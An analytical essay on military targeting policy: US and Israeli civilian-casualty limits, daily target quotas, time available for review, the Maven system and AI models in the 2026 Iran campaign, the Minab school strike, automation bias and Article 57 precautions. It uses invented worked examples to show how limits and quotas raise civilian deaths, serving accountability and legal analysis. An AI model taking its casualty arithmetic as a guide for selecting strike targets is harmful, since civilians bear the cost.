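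A few months later Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers beforehand. According to Gersten, a commander with an NCV of 6 who saw four people could then tell the lawyers to stand down. If he remembers the purpose correctly, the limit began as a way to stop lawyers from blocking strikes. But this is one man's account, given some twenty years later, and others at the conference may have wanted to protect civilians.

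NCVs are classified, so the public knows only what insiders have disclosed. The limit for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 was 30. During much of the Obama administration, including the war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, it was zero for most targets, until the military relaxed its rules at the end of 2016. The limit also depended on the target. Gersten said it was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. Lattimer (2023), in *Assessing Israel's Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, writes that the values used in Afghanistan and Iraq varied by operation, that the median was in single digits, and that Britain and some other European countries tolerated fewer deaths than the United States. Neither Lattimer nor Defense Daily gives a separate figure for Afghanistan.

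Gersten, by then a senior officer in the campaign against Islamic State, sometimes needed authority to risk more civilian deaths than the limit allowed. He would phone General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, waking him to ask for authority to risk 15 deaths. Gersten said Austin told him "100 times out of 100" to do what he thought best. On this evidence, Austin never refused a request. But Gersten may have asked only when his case was strong, and an officer who has to wake a four-star general will probably decide against making some weaker requests.

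The Pentagon removed NCVs from its doctrine in 2018. Its spokesman, Mike Howard, said "we did not find them to be either effective or useful", and the Pentagon counted their removal among the lessons of the war against Islamic State. Outsiders have offered fuller reasons:

- Marc Garlasco, who selected targets for the 2003 invasion, said a limit served little purpose if nobody could trust the estimate that staff compared with it.
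- David Deptula, a retired general, objected to a limit of zero in particular. He said it went far beyond the law and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.
- Lattimer reports a worry that any ceiling obscures the duty to avoid or minimise harm below it.

The number also had defenders. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called it a "forcing mechanism" and said that without it nobody had to discuss how many civilian deaths were acceptable. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to better outcomes for civilians, though he gave no figures. It is hard to test this by comparing strikes before and after the rules loosened at the end of 2016, because coalition forces were then fighting their way into Mosul, a crowded city where deaths would probably have risen under any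 limit.

### Whether a US number has returned since 2025

Nobody appears to have reported a new US casualty limit since the start of 2025. One could exist in classified rules of engagement, but in public officials have mostly talked about giving commanders more freedom. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said US forces were fighting Iran with "maximum authorities" and "no stupid rules of engagement" (Savage, *Pete Hegseth boasts of ‘maximum’ engagement from US in Iran*). Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the administration also lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force. This can have the same effect as raising a limit, since fewer strikes go to a senior officer for approval.

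In May 2026 Admiral Cooper told his forces that protecting civilians was part of "every target nomination". Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) quotes his memo at length but gives no numerical limit on civilian deaths. Members of Congress seem to know little more. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Luján (2026), senators asked Hegseth whether staff had made a collateral damage estimate and whether they had foreseen civilian harm before a missile attack that killed at least 21 people at a school and sports hall in Lamerd, Iran.

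The United States gave up the NCV in 2018. Garlasco said that a wider programme, called civilian harm mitigation, had replaced it. The programme included training, teams that tracked casualties, and investigations that fed lessons back into planning. According to Lawfare, the Pentagon's inspector general found that by 2025 the department had fully implemented none of the 11 objectives in its 2022 plan for this work. Hegseth then cut most of the programme in 2025, against the advice of senior officers. Rose and Allam (2026) say in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that a partial restoration is possible.

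According to Senator Reed, in *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*, the 153 civilians whom the Pentagon acknowledged killing in 2025 died in three strikes on Yemen, one of which killed up to 80 at the Ras Isa fuel port. Under a limit of 30, an accurate estimate would have sent that strike to a higher authority. Outsiders can no longer find out whether staff underestimated the deaths, expecting 10 for example, or whether they expected 80 and someone accepted that number. In the second case, an auditor should ask who accepted it.

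### The Israeli limits

According to Kingsley, Israeli protocols contain four levels of risk. Level Zero forbids soldiers to put any civilian at risk. Levels One, Two and Three allow up to 5, 10 and 20 civilian deaths per strike, respectively. After the Hamas attack, the high command changed the rules several times in a few months.

| Date | Rule reported by Kingsley |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Often no expected deaths, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more |
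| 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 per strike becomes standard |
| 8 October | Strikes may also endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total |
| Two days later | The daily limit ends |
| 5 November | Special permission needed above 10 for low-ranking militants who pose no imminent threat to Israeli infantry |
| Late January 2024 | Special permission needed for nearly all strikes above 10, except on the most senior Hamas commanders |

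Even after January, mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered 10 civilians or fewer.

Senior generals, and sometimes politicians, occasionally allowed many more civilian deaths. Four officers said that a few approved strikes on Hamas leaders each endangered more than 100 civilians. Three of them said one target was Ibrahim Biari, a commander whom the military said it killed in the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023. Airwars counted at least 126 civilian deaths from that strike, including 69 children, while Hamas denied that a commander had died. An Israeli spokesman said the bombs were meant to destroy tunnels and that the collapse of nearby buildings "cannot be avoided". Lattimer answers that if the collapse was foreseeable, the military's estimate of civilian deaths should have included it. Because that estimate is not public, he relies on the location and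 the size of the bombs to conclude that Israel accepted several times more civilian deaths than the United States or Britain had in any operation against Islamic State.

The military maintains that the new rules were lawful. It says the scale of the Hamas attack, the tunnels and the fighters hiding among civilians affect which targets it can choose and which precautions are feasible. A senior officer told the New York Times that the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat and also feared an invasion from Lebanon.

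### How a limit becomes an allowance

The high command explicitly set the limit of 20 in an order. The public learned of it only in December 2024, but an investigator could find out who issued it and when. No reported order determined how often officers would use the full 20. That depended on how many names were on the lists, whether the air force struck at night, which bombs it used and how many targets each unit had to find. Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as in any comparable period it had recorded anywhere.

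Suppose a program that ignores civilians nominates 100 targets. Staff expect 40 of the strikes to kill 2 civilians each, 30 to kill 8, 20 to kill 15, and 10 to kill 30. Suppose also that officers approve every strike they are allowed to approve alone.

| Limit per strike (invented figures) | Strikes approved without a superior | Expected deaths in those strikes | Strikes sent to a superior |
|---|---|---|---|
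| 5 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| 10 | 70 | 320 | 30 |
| 20 | 90 | 620 | 10 |

Raising the limit from 5 to 20 slightly more than doubles the number of strikes that go ahead without a superior's approval and increases expected civilian deaths nearly eightfold. This can happen without anyone intending it. The program ranks targets as before, an analyst estimates that a strike will kill 15 civilians, and an officer lets it go ahead because 15 is below the limit.

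The limit also affects how hard staff look for a less harmful plan. With a limit of 5, an analyst who expects 8 deaths can avoid a call to headquarters by finding a smaller bomb, a better hour or a stretch of open road. A limit of 20 removes that practical reason to look, because the strike needs no call. If staff could have found such changes for 15 of the 30 strikes with 8 expected deaths, and reduced the figure to 2 each, total expected deaths would have fallen by 90. The law still requires precautions under the higher limit, but someone has to insist that staff take them.

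An approval limit works as an allowance only if nobody earlier in the process gives weight to deaths below the limit and officers seldom refuse strikes within it. Engineers can change the first condition by including civilian deaths in the program's objective. The Israeli military has not published how often officers refused such strikes in Gaza.

### Limits per strike and per day

Suppose officers approve 250 strikes in a day, each with 4 expected civilian deaths. Every strike is well within a limit of 20, but the total is

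250 × 4 = 1,000

A daily limit of 500 would have stopped them after 125 strikes.

A lawyer could find each of the 250 strikes proportionate without anyone considering the total of a thousand deaths. Lattimer quotes a description of the US-led campaigns in Mosul and Raqqa as "death by a thousand proportional strikes". As the Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don’t* (2026) explains, the law assesses specific attacks and not total civilian deaths in a war, so a limit on the total is a policy that a military may adopt or drop.

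A daily limit can also affect the choice between two strikes that are both within the limit per strike. If there were a hundred men like the one with the flat and the car, striking them all at home would be expected to kill 600 civilians, which is over the daily limit of 500. The army could stay within that limit by striking 80 at home and 20 on the road, but it would kill 82 of the men instead of 90. A limit of 20 civilian deaths per strike would have allowed all hundred strikes on homes.

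The Israeli daily limit of 500 civilian deaths was probably too high to restrict strikes often. Gaza's health ministry recorded more than 15,000 deaths in the first two months, an average of roughly 250 a day, including fighters. If the military's estimates had matched that toll, an average day would have reached about half the limit. The authorities in Gaza occasionally reported daily tolls above 500, but it is unclear how many of the dead were civilians or whether they all died on the same day.

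Military officials described the daily limit as a precaution meant to cap the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point whom the New York Times consulted, warned that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota they had to reach. Both could be right, since those who set a limit cannot control how a tired officer under pressure to produce targets will understand it. The limit lasted two days, too short a time to show how officers interpreted it.

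### Whether a limit changes the decision

The fullest defence of the Israeli limits is The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, by Geoffrey Corn and Charles Wald, whom a lawyer stopped from striking Mullah Omar. Corn is a former senior law-of-war adviser to the US Army, according to CERL's *Corn refutes claims that Israel’s rules of engagement became more permissive*. He and Wald argue that a casualty limit only sends riskier decisions to more experienced commanders. It does not define how much harm is lawful, so a strike may be disproportionate even within the limit, or proportionate above it. They say an officer with authority to risk 20 deaths must still weigh them against the value of the target and take every feasible precaution. They add that armies normally give junior commanders more authority in a large ground war, and that keeping any limit at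 all showed respect for the law.

They are right about the law, and the limit of 20 is not a legal standard. Their defence of the October order is weaker. They stress that the value of killing one enemy varies greatly with his role. If so, a rule meant to refer hard cases to senior officers should set a lower limit for a foot soldier than for a battalion commander. The US values that Gersten described varied in this way, and so did the Israeli rule from 5 November. But the October order gave mid-ranking officers the same limit of 20 even for the lowest-ranking fighters.

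Jessica Dorsey, a scholar of international law, accepts that militaries did not intend these limits to define lawful harm but thinks they influence judgement anyway. Psychologists call the tendency to judge later information against the first number one hears *anchoring*. An officer told the limit is 20 deaths may find 12 modest, but might have found 12 shocking if the limit were 5. Dorsey also argues that, under the law, an attacker should first do everything feasible to avoid harm and only then ask whether the remaining harm is excessive. If a commander starts from a number of deaths already approved in principle, looking for ways to avoid them can seem optional. She expects targeting software to make this worse, because its speed leaves less time for doubt and its figures look more exact than they are.

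Gersten's recollections give her some support. When he had to exceed the NCV, he said, he and his superiors "defaulted to the basic laws of armed conflict and proportionality". This could mean that below the NCV they relied on the number instead, though he may only have meant that the final judgement was always his.

The drop in Israeli precautions supports her argument less than it seems to. In 2014 the air force gave neighbours of the Islamic Jihad commander Shaldan al-Najjar several warnings before it bombed his home, and nobody died. In 2023 it gave none before the strike that killed him and 20 relatives. But the high command had made warning shots optional on 7 October, so officers could have left them out without being anchored by the number 20. The warnings in 2014 had also let al-Najjar escape, which is the kind of drawback Wald and Corn have in mind when they say a precaution must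 be feasible.

### Evidence that would decide between them

Wald and Corn complain that the New York Times ignored numerous proposals that commanders cancelled although they had the authority to approve them. They give no count, but the most useful record would be one of all proposals, including those refused. An auditor could sort them by expected deaths and by the target's rank. If Corn is right, the auditor should find that officers refused more often as expected deaths rose from 1 to 20, and most often when the target was junior. If officers approved nearly everything up to 20, they were treating the limit as an allowance.

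The change on 5 November allows a sharper test. Both before and after that date, mid-ranking officers could approve a strike on a low-ranking militant with 8 expected deaths. If the limit only determines who makes the decision, they should have approved such strikes as often as before. If anchoring matters, approvals should have fallen, because 8 is well below a limit of 20 but close to a limit of 10. Foreign criticism and a shortage of munitions could also have reduced approvals in those weeks, so the auditor should compare these strikes with strikes on targets that the new rule did not cover.

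A cluster of estimates at 19 and 20 would also be worth investigating, though it could have an innocent cause. Staff may have switched to a smaller bomb to get under the limit, as the limit's defenders hope, or they may have lowered the estimate without changing the plan. The earlier drafts in each target's folder should show which happened.

Testing Dorsey's claim about precautions requires a record of the alternatives that staff considered. If they looked at other hours and places for strikes with 25 expected deaths but not for strikes with 15, the limit was displacing the duty to take precautions. A military could test anchoring directly without opening any strike records. It could give several hundred officers the same invented case, with 12 expected deaths and a junior target. It could tell some that the limit is 5, some that it is 20 and some that there is none, then count how many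 in each group recommend the strike and how many ask for another plan.

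## Checking what speed and volume do to review

Every check described so far takes staff time. Someone has to confirm who the target is, count the people around him, look for a less harmful plan and decide whether the expected deaths are acceptable. If a commander demands more targets per day from the same number of staff, they have less time for each of these tasks. The number of targets per day is then an objective that commanders set through orders and quotas, even though it appears in no code.

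### What a daily quota rewards

Suppose a team of analysts has 100 working hours a day to check names that a program has proposed, and that one name in ten is wrong. A quick check takes half an hour and catches no mistakes. A full check takes two hours and catches four mistakes in five. The air force then strikes the home of each remaining man. As in the earlier example of the flat, the probability that he is there is 0.9, and each strike kills 6 other people on average.

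| One day's work (invented figures) | Quick check | Full check |
|---|---|---|
| Names checked | 200 | 50 |
| Strikes | 200 | 46 |
| Fighters killed | 162 | 40.5 |
| Civilians killed | 1,218 | 277 |
| Civilians killed in strikes on the wrong man | 138 | 7 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 6.09 | 6.02 |

A commander who counts targets will prefer the quick check. With it, the army also kills four times as many fighters, which it may badly want to do. But deaths in strikes on the wrong man rise about twentyfold, and an auditor who looked only at civilian deaths per strike would see almost no change.

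A quota also pushes analysts towards strikes on homes, because they can look up an address in minutes. An analyst who drops a doubtful name falls further behind the quota, unless the commander counts rejected names as work done.

### Quotas and the exhausted target bank in Gaza

A target bank is a stock of targets that analysts have researched in advance. Kingsley reports that the Israeli military used up much of its bank within days of 7 October 2023, and that officers then had to propose a certain number of new targets each day.

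Older figures help explain the shortage. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war, according to +972 Magazine. But in the first five days of the 2023 war, the air force bombed 2,687 targets, or about 537 a day. At that rate, the target bank would have shrunk by more than 400 a day even with 100 new targets a day. The military could have slowed the bombing, but it chose to find targets faster.

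One of the magazine's sources said that his unit felt its superiors judged it by how many targets it produced. An officer who made the 20-second checks on Lavender's output told Abraham that he handled dozens of names a day and contributed nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 names. At 20 seconds each, one person could check them all in about 206 hours, or 17 twelve-hour shifts.

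This account conflicts with the military's, in which an analyst independently verifies every target. Nobody can consult a second source of intelligence in 20 seconds, so comparing the times at which each reviewer opened and approved a file would show which account is right for each unit.

### Maven and the 2026 Iran campaign

In March 2026 the US deputy secretary of defense told Pentagon leaders that the Maven Smart System would become a program of record. According to Bot Mutiny, this status secures the system's place across the military. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the system had more than 100,000 users by September.

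In the Iran campaign, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it also identified the US unit best placed to strike each target and generated plans covering the direction of attack and the munition. By the time such a plan reaches an officer, the software may have made several choices that officers used to make.

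It is less clear how far AI chose the targets. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's model Claude, used inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude "does not directly create targets" and helps identify points of interest. Both reports could describe the same output, since a point of interest becomes a target once an analyst puts it on a list.

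The United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as staff could process before Maven, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). In June the Pentagon's AI chief made a sworn declaration for a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. He stated that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". He measured the result in munitions, targets and hours, as an organisation with a throughput objective would. Airwars has counted 17,000 US and Israeli targets over 40 days.

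These figures may not cover the same thing. If the first two both describe the whole US campaign, the pace fell by about two-thirds after the first day. But the declaration's figure may include only strikes that involved Grok.

### Review time per target

The Pentagon has not disclosed how many people reviewed these targets, but anyone can work out the time available for an assumed number:

minutes per target = reviewers × hours worked per day × 60 ÷ targets per day

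The table assumes that each reviewer works a 12-hour shift and does nothing else.

| Pace | Targets per day | With 10 reviewers | With 50 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Maven (a tenth of the first-day figure) | 100 | 72 minutes | 6 hours |
| 17,000 in 40 days | 425 | 17 minutes | 85 minutes |
| 2,000 in 96 hours | 500 | 14 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 1,000 in 24 hours | 1,000 | 7 minutes | 36 minutes |

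If an intelligence analyst, a collateral damage analyst and a lawyer each check every target, the three checks have to fit into this time. At the first-day pace, 50 reviewers would have 12 minutes for each check, and 10 reviewers would have less than two and a half minutes. The row for 17,000 targets understates the time available, because Israel had its own reviewers.

A larger uncertainty is when the review took place. Iran's bases and radar sites do not move, so US staff could have examined many of them long before the war. If 50 people spread the review of 1,000 targets over ten days, they would have had six hours for each. However, press accounts of the Minab investigation suggest that staff had much less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars, after an order for an extensive assault in late February.

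Reviewers can also divide their time unevenly, spending little on a radar in the desert and more on a depot beside a block of flats. This works only if they know which targets are near civilians. In Minab, the database listed a school as part of a military site, so the school would have looked like a target that needed little review.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during lessons. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

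The Pentagon has not published its investigation, but in September Bloomberg described the findings, citing officials involved, and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises them. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By 2017 it had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base next door, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. A US analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not linked to the main intelligence database, which still listed the site as military seven years later.

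The investigators reportedly named old intelligence and imagery, staff cuts, and overreliance on AI as causes. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the school. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike.

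No AI error has been publicly established. Overreliance on software is a human failure, so Erfan's headline goes further than the findings beneath it. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and that it is "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, though, it added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. Some staff involved in the Minab strike apparently thought the software was checking how old the intelligence was, but Palantir says the software was never meant to do this. An auditor should therefore ask who was responsible for that check.

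More reviewers might not have helped. Semafor points out that people who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Suppose that three reviewers each miss an out-of-date entry one time in five. If they use separate sources, all three will miss it less than once in a hundred times (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If they all rely on the same database and one misses it, the others probably will too.

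More time might not have helped either, if commanders ignored what reviewers found. Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. It matters a great deal whether those warnings were about this site or only about the age of the database in general, and the published accounts do not make that clear.

The military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school, an official told the Associated Press (2026), but outsiders have waited months for an explanation. An outside general reportedly submitted a first version of the investigation in April, but Central Command kept it, according to KEYT. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had not ordered the usual review of the intelligence. The Pentagon's own centre for civilian protection, which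 fell from 40 staff to nine in 2025, may not investigate the case, according to The Intercept (2026). In October officials planned to withhold the report until after the elections of 3 November, and it does not appear to have been published since.

Others have reached conclusions without it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and wrote that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The US State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

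### The Somalia study

A single strike cannot show whether faster targeting makes civilian deaths more common. The study of Somalia by Airwars and The Intercept comes closest to measuring this. Shabibi compared the two years before December 2017 with the two years after, because the journalist Katrina Manson reports in her book *Project Maven* that US forces introduced Maven's computer vision at Baledogle airbase that month. Alleged US strikes recorded by Airwars rose from 64 to 153, and its minimum count of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79.

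The number of strikes rose by far too much for chance to explain. The share that harmed civilians also rose, from about 1 in 7 (roughly 9 of 64 strikes) to just over 1 in 5 (roughly 31 of 153), but chance could easily explain that increase. If the true risk had stayed the same, a gap at least that wide would still appear about one time in four. The figures are therefore much stronger evidence that strikes increased than that each strike became more likely to harm civilians.

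The looser strike rules described earlier could explain the increase in strikes even if software played no part. The Trump administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. Shabibi acknowledges these changes and says it is almost impossible to isolate the role of AI.

The counts have problems too. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that Airwars' broad criteria may lead it to attribute other countries' strikes to the United States. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only incidents that US forces confirmed or for which Airwars graded the reporting as fair. The study's minimum for just four of those years is 104 (25 + 79), which exceeds Airwars' minimum for the whole period, so unless Airwars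 has revised its records, the study probably includes weaker reports too. The official count is hardly a better guide, since US forces have confirmed only 5 civilian deaths in the whole campaign.

It is also uncertain how much Maven could do at the time. Manson writes that the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. Engineers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so they may have worked better there. Shabibi's main conclusion, that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm, holds despite all these doubts, but a claim that AI increased harm would not. To test that claim, the Pentagon would have to separate the strikes that used Maven from those that did not, and compare them within the same months and under the same rules.

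### Whether human approval makes the objective irrelevant

When people worry about what military software maximises, militaries answer that a person approves every strike and is free to refuse, so the software decides nothing.

There are good reasons for this view. The officer is legally responsible, can see things in a file that a program would miss, and can send a proposal back. Analysts also chose what to show commanders long before there was software, and few people thought this made the commanders' decisions meaningless.

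But the officer judges the option on the screen and usually cannot see the ones that the program discarded. In the invented example, the rate for striking the flat is 6.7 civilian deaths per success compared with not striking, and 12.5 compared with striking on the road. An officer who will accept a rate of 10 approves the flat when it is the only option shown, because 6.7 is less than 10, but chooses the road when both are shown, because 12.5 is more than 10. The officer decides freely and carefully each time, but 5 more civilians are expected to die when the program shows only the flat.

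Extra time would not by itself correct this. An officer could study the flat for an hour, confirm the man's identity, recount the neighbours and still not learn about the road. Rejecting the flat as a target would not bring up the road as an alternative either, so it would, to the officer, seem only to let the man go.

Human analysts also leave out alternatives, but a commander can ask an analyst what else was possible and may get an answer. A program can also be built to show its second and third choices. If it isn't, it leaves out the same kind of alternative every time, because it applies the same ranking to every target.

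Software can also identify a target that nobody would otherwise have considered. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack on it. A man named Barakat, who says he was on his way home from work at an olive press, lost his right arm, and two of his friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The detection was correct and a human decided to attack, but that decision arose only because Maven had detected the vehicle.

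The legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock, who co-wrote the analysis of Lavender mentioned earlier, argues that proportionality requires a commander to reason about harm and advantage, which is not how machine learning arrives at its output. Even a system that only supplies information can shape that reasoning, because its biases and errors pass into the commander's assessment, where they are hard to see. An officer who reads "militant, at home, three civilians expected" starts the legal assessment with the target's identity, the location and the expected harm already filled in. The officer may think hard about whether three deaths are excessive without ever asking how that estimate was made.

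Some witnesses similarly told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Several bills now before Congress would add requirements for testing and human judgement.

### Automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when they have evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. It would make the problem worse, because reviewers would miss faults in the option they are shown.

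In the best-known experiment in a security setting, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If the result carries over to the military, a short training course could make reviewers more trusting without making them more careful. However, the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and an officer who has seen a strike go wrong may behave differently.

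The hospital study described earlier provides suggestive evidence from real work. Doctors there could overrule a biased score, but their decisions barely changed its effect on who got help.

The harm done by deferring to the software depends on its quality. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent of the time in snow, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. An analyst who deferred to that version would have done worse than one working alone. Today's systems are much better, but this gives reviewers little reason to keep checking them. If a program is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who always agrees with it is nearly always right, but at 1,000 targets a day the program still makes ten daily mistakes.

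### The military case for speed

Commanders have good reasons to want speed. A missile launcher that fires and moves may be in range for only a few minutes, and its next salvo could hit a city. A force that attacks many fixed sites at once can disable them before the enemy disperses its weapons or takes shelter. That could explain the pace of the first day in Iran better than a desire for high target counts. A shorter war may also kill fewer civilians than a long one, although nobody can know this when the war begins.

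Speed could improve review. Just Security, which is mostly critical, accepts that faster processing might help reduce civilian harm. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was essential to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The spokesperson gave no figures, but the claim is plausible if staff use the time they save to check targets.

Suppose it once took four hours to build a target file and one hour to review it, and software cuts the building time to ten minutes. If the army keeps the full hour of review, each target takes 70 minutes instead of 300, and the same staff can handle more than four times as many. If it cuts the review to five minutes, each target takes 15 minutes, and they can handle 20 times as many. The shorter review is necessary only if a commander demands more targets than the staff can handle with a full hour of review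 for each.

A launcher preparing to fire may justify a five-minute review, but a building that has stood in the same place for years seldom does, unless the plan depends on surprise. An auditor could sort past strikes by how long the target would have remained available and compare the review times. If staff reviewed buildings as quickly as launchers, the urgency came from the quota or the plan of attack, and the auditor should ask whoever set that quota or plan what the military would have lost by spending more hours on review.

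## Testing the settings against proportionality and precaution

Whether a strike is lawful can also depend on what an army would lose by waiting. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires feasible precautions against civilian harm, even harm that is not excessive. Several of the settings described so far, including the hour of a strike and the preference for homes, can therefore be unlawful even when the resulting strikes are proportionate.

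### What Article 57 requires

The article opens with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. It then lists precautions for attacks, which Quéguiner (2006) explains one by one in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*.

Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Quéguiner, then a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), writes that a commander may attack only when convinced of this on all the available information, and that bombing on mere suspicion is unlawful. He doubts that US strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 met this standard, because US forces located the leaders through their satellite phones, and a phone may change hands before the attack. He adds that the attacker must update the information if time passes between the plan and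 the attack. This matters for the gaps of several hours reported from Gaza, because a wanted man's flat is only a civilian home once he has left.

Planners must also take all feasible precautions in choosing the "means and methods" of attack. Means are weapons, and Quéguiner takes methods to include the time, place and direction of an attack. In the Second World War, Allied bombers hit factories in occupied countries when the workers were away. In the 1991 Gulf War, pilots were advised to attack city bridges lengthwise, so that a bomb released too early or too late would fall into the river and not on houses. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) mention tracking a target until he is away from civilians, a tactic that closely fits the invented example.

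Quéguiner concludes that states do not have to buy the most precise weapons, but that those that own them must use them where practically possible. Schmitt and Schauss would let a commander save a scarce weapon for a later phase of the war. The reported Israeli practice of using unguided bombs on junior militants is therefore easier to defend if guidance kits were running out than if officers thought the men were not worth the expense.

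Article 57(3) requires an attacker choosing between military objectives that offer a similar advantage to select the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least. A program that ranks junior fighters by how certain their locations are makes this choice constantly. If two men have equal rank, it puts the one who sleeps beside his children above the one who lives alone and moves about. The rule has less force if the army intends to attack both men, because the program then decides only who is attacked first.

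### Which states the rules bind

More than 170 states, including Britain, France, Germany, Russia and Ukraine, have joined the Protocol, so Article 57 binds them as treaty law. The United States and Israel have not joined, but they are still bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they regard them as law. According to the ICRC, customary rules on the conduct of hostilities exist alongside the Protocol and apply both to wars between states and to conflicts with armed groups.

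In *Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel* (2006), the Supreme Court of Israel confirmed that the Protocol's customary provisions are part of Israeli law. The United States accepts most of Article 57 as custom, but Schmitt and Schauss point out that the Defense Department's law of war manual rejects Article 57(3).

The American objection matters mainly when a program chooses between two different men. For the man with the flat and the car, the choice is between two ways of attacking the same person, so it falls under means and methods, which the United States accepts.

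### How a preference for homes can breach the duty of precaution

A precaution is *feasible* if it is practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. That definition comes from a 1980 weapons treaty, and several states have since applied it to the Protocol. The US manual lists considerations such as the effect on the mission, the risk to the attacker's own forces, the time and money required, and how many civilians the precaution is likely to spare.

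The law therefore allows a commander to consider how certain a target's location is. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of a smaller bomb that would harm fewer civilians but is less likely to achieve its purpose. The commander may count the lower chance of success as a military disadvantage, and may do the same for a strike on the road, which is less likely to kill the man. But the commander has to weigh that disadvantage against the civilian harm avoided, and a program that ranks only by certainty never makes this comparison.

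Schmitt and Schauss propose that a commander may refuse a precaution only if its military disadvantage is excessive in relation to the civilian harm, when each is multiplied by its probability. They offer this as a way of thinking and warn against calculating with it. Invented numbers can still show how the rule differs from proportionality.

Suppose a commander could say that killing this man is worth *V* civilian deaths, and suppose "excessive" means at least twice as large. The strike on the flat has a 0.9 probability of success and 6 expected civilian deaths, so it is disproportionate if 6 is at least twice 0.9*V*, that is, if *V* is about 3.3 or less. Moving the strike to the road lowers the probability of success by 0.4 and expected civilian deaths by 5. The commander may refuse to move it only if 0.4*V* is at least twice 5, that is, if *V* is 25 or more.

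| Value of killing the man, in civilian deaths (invented figures) | Is the flat proportionate? | May the commander refuse the road as infeasible? | What the commander may strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | No | No | Neither, since the road is disproportionate too |
| More than 1, up to 3.3 | No | No | The road |
| More than 3.3, below 25 | Yes | No | The road |
| 25 or more | Yes | Yes | Either |

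In the third row, a lawyer who checked only proportionality would approve a strike on the flat that would breach the duty of precaution. If the army can make up to three attempts on the road, choosing the road over the flat lowers the probability of success by only 0.025 and spares 4.25 people. The commander could then insist on the flat only if *V* were at least 340.

Schmitt and Schauss say they chose "excessive" to stress military considerations, but in their formula the word favours civilians. Under a simple comparison of harms and benefits, the commander could refuse the road at any *V* above 12.5, the implied trade-off rate calculated earlier.

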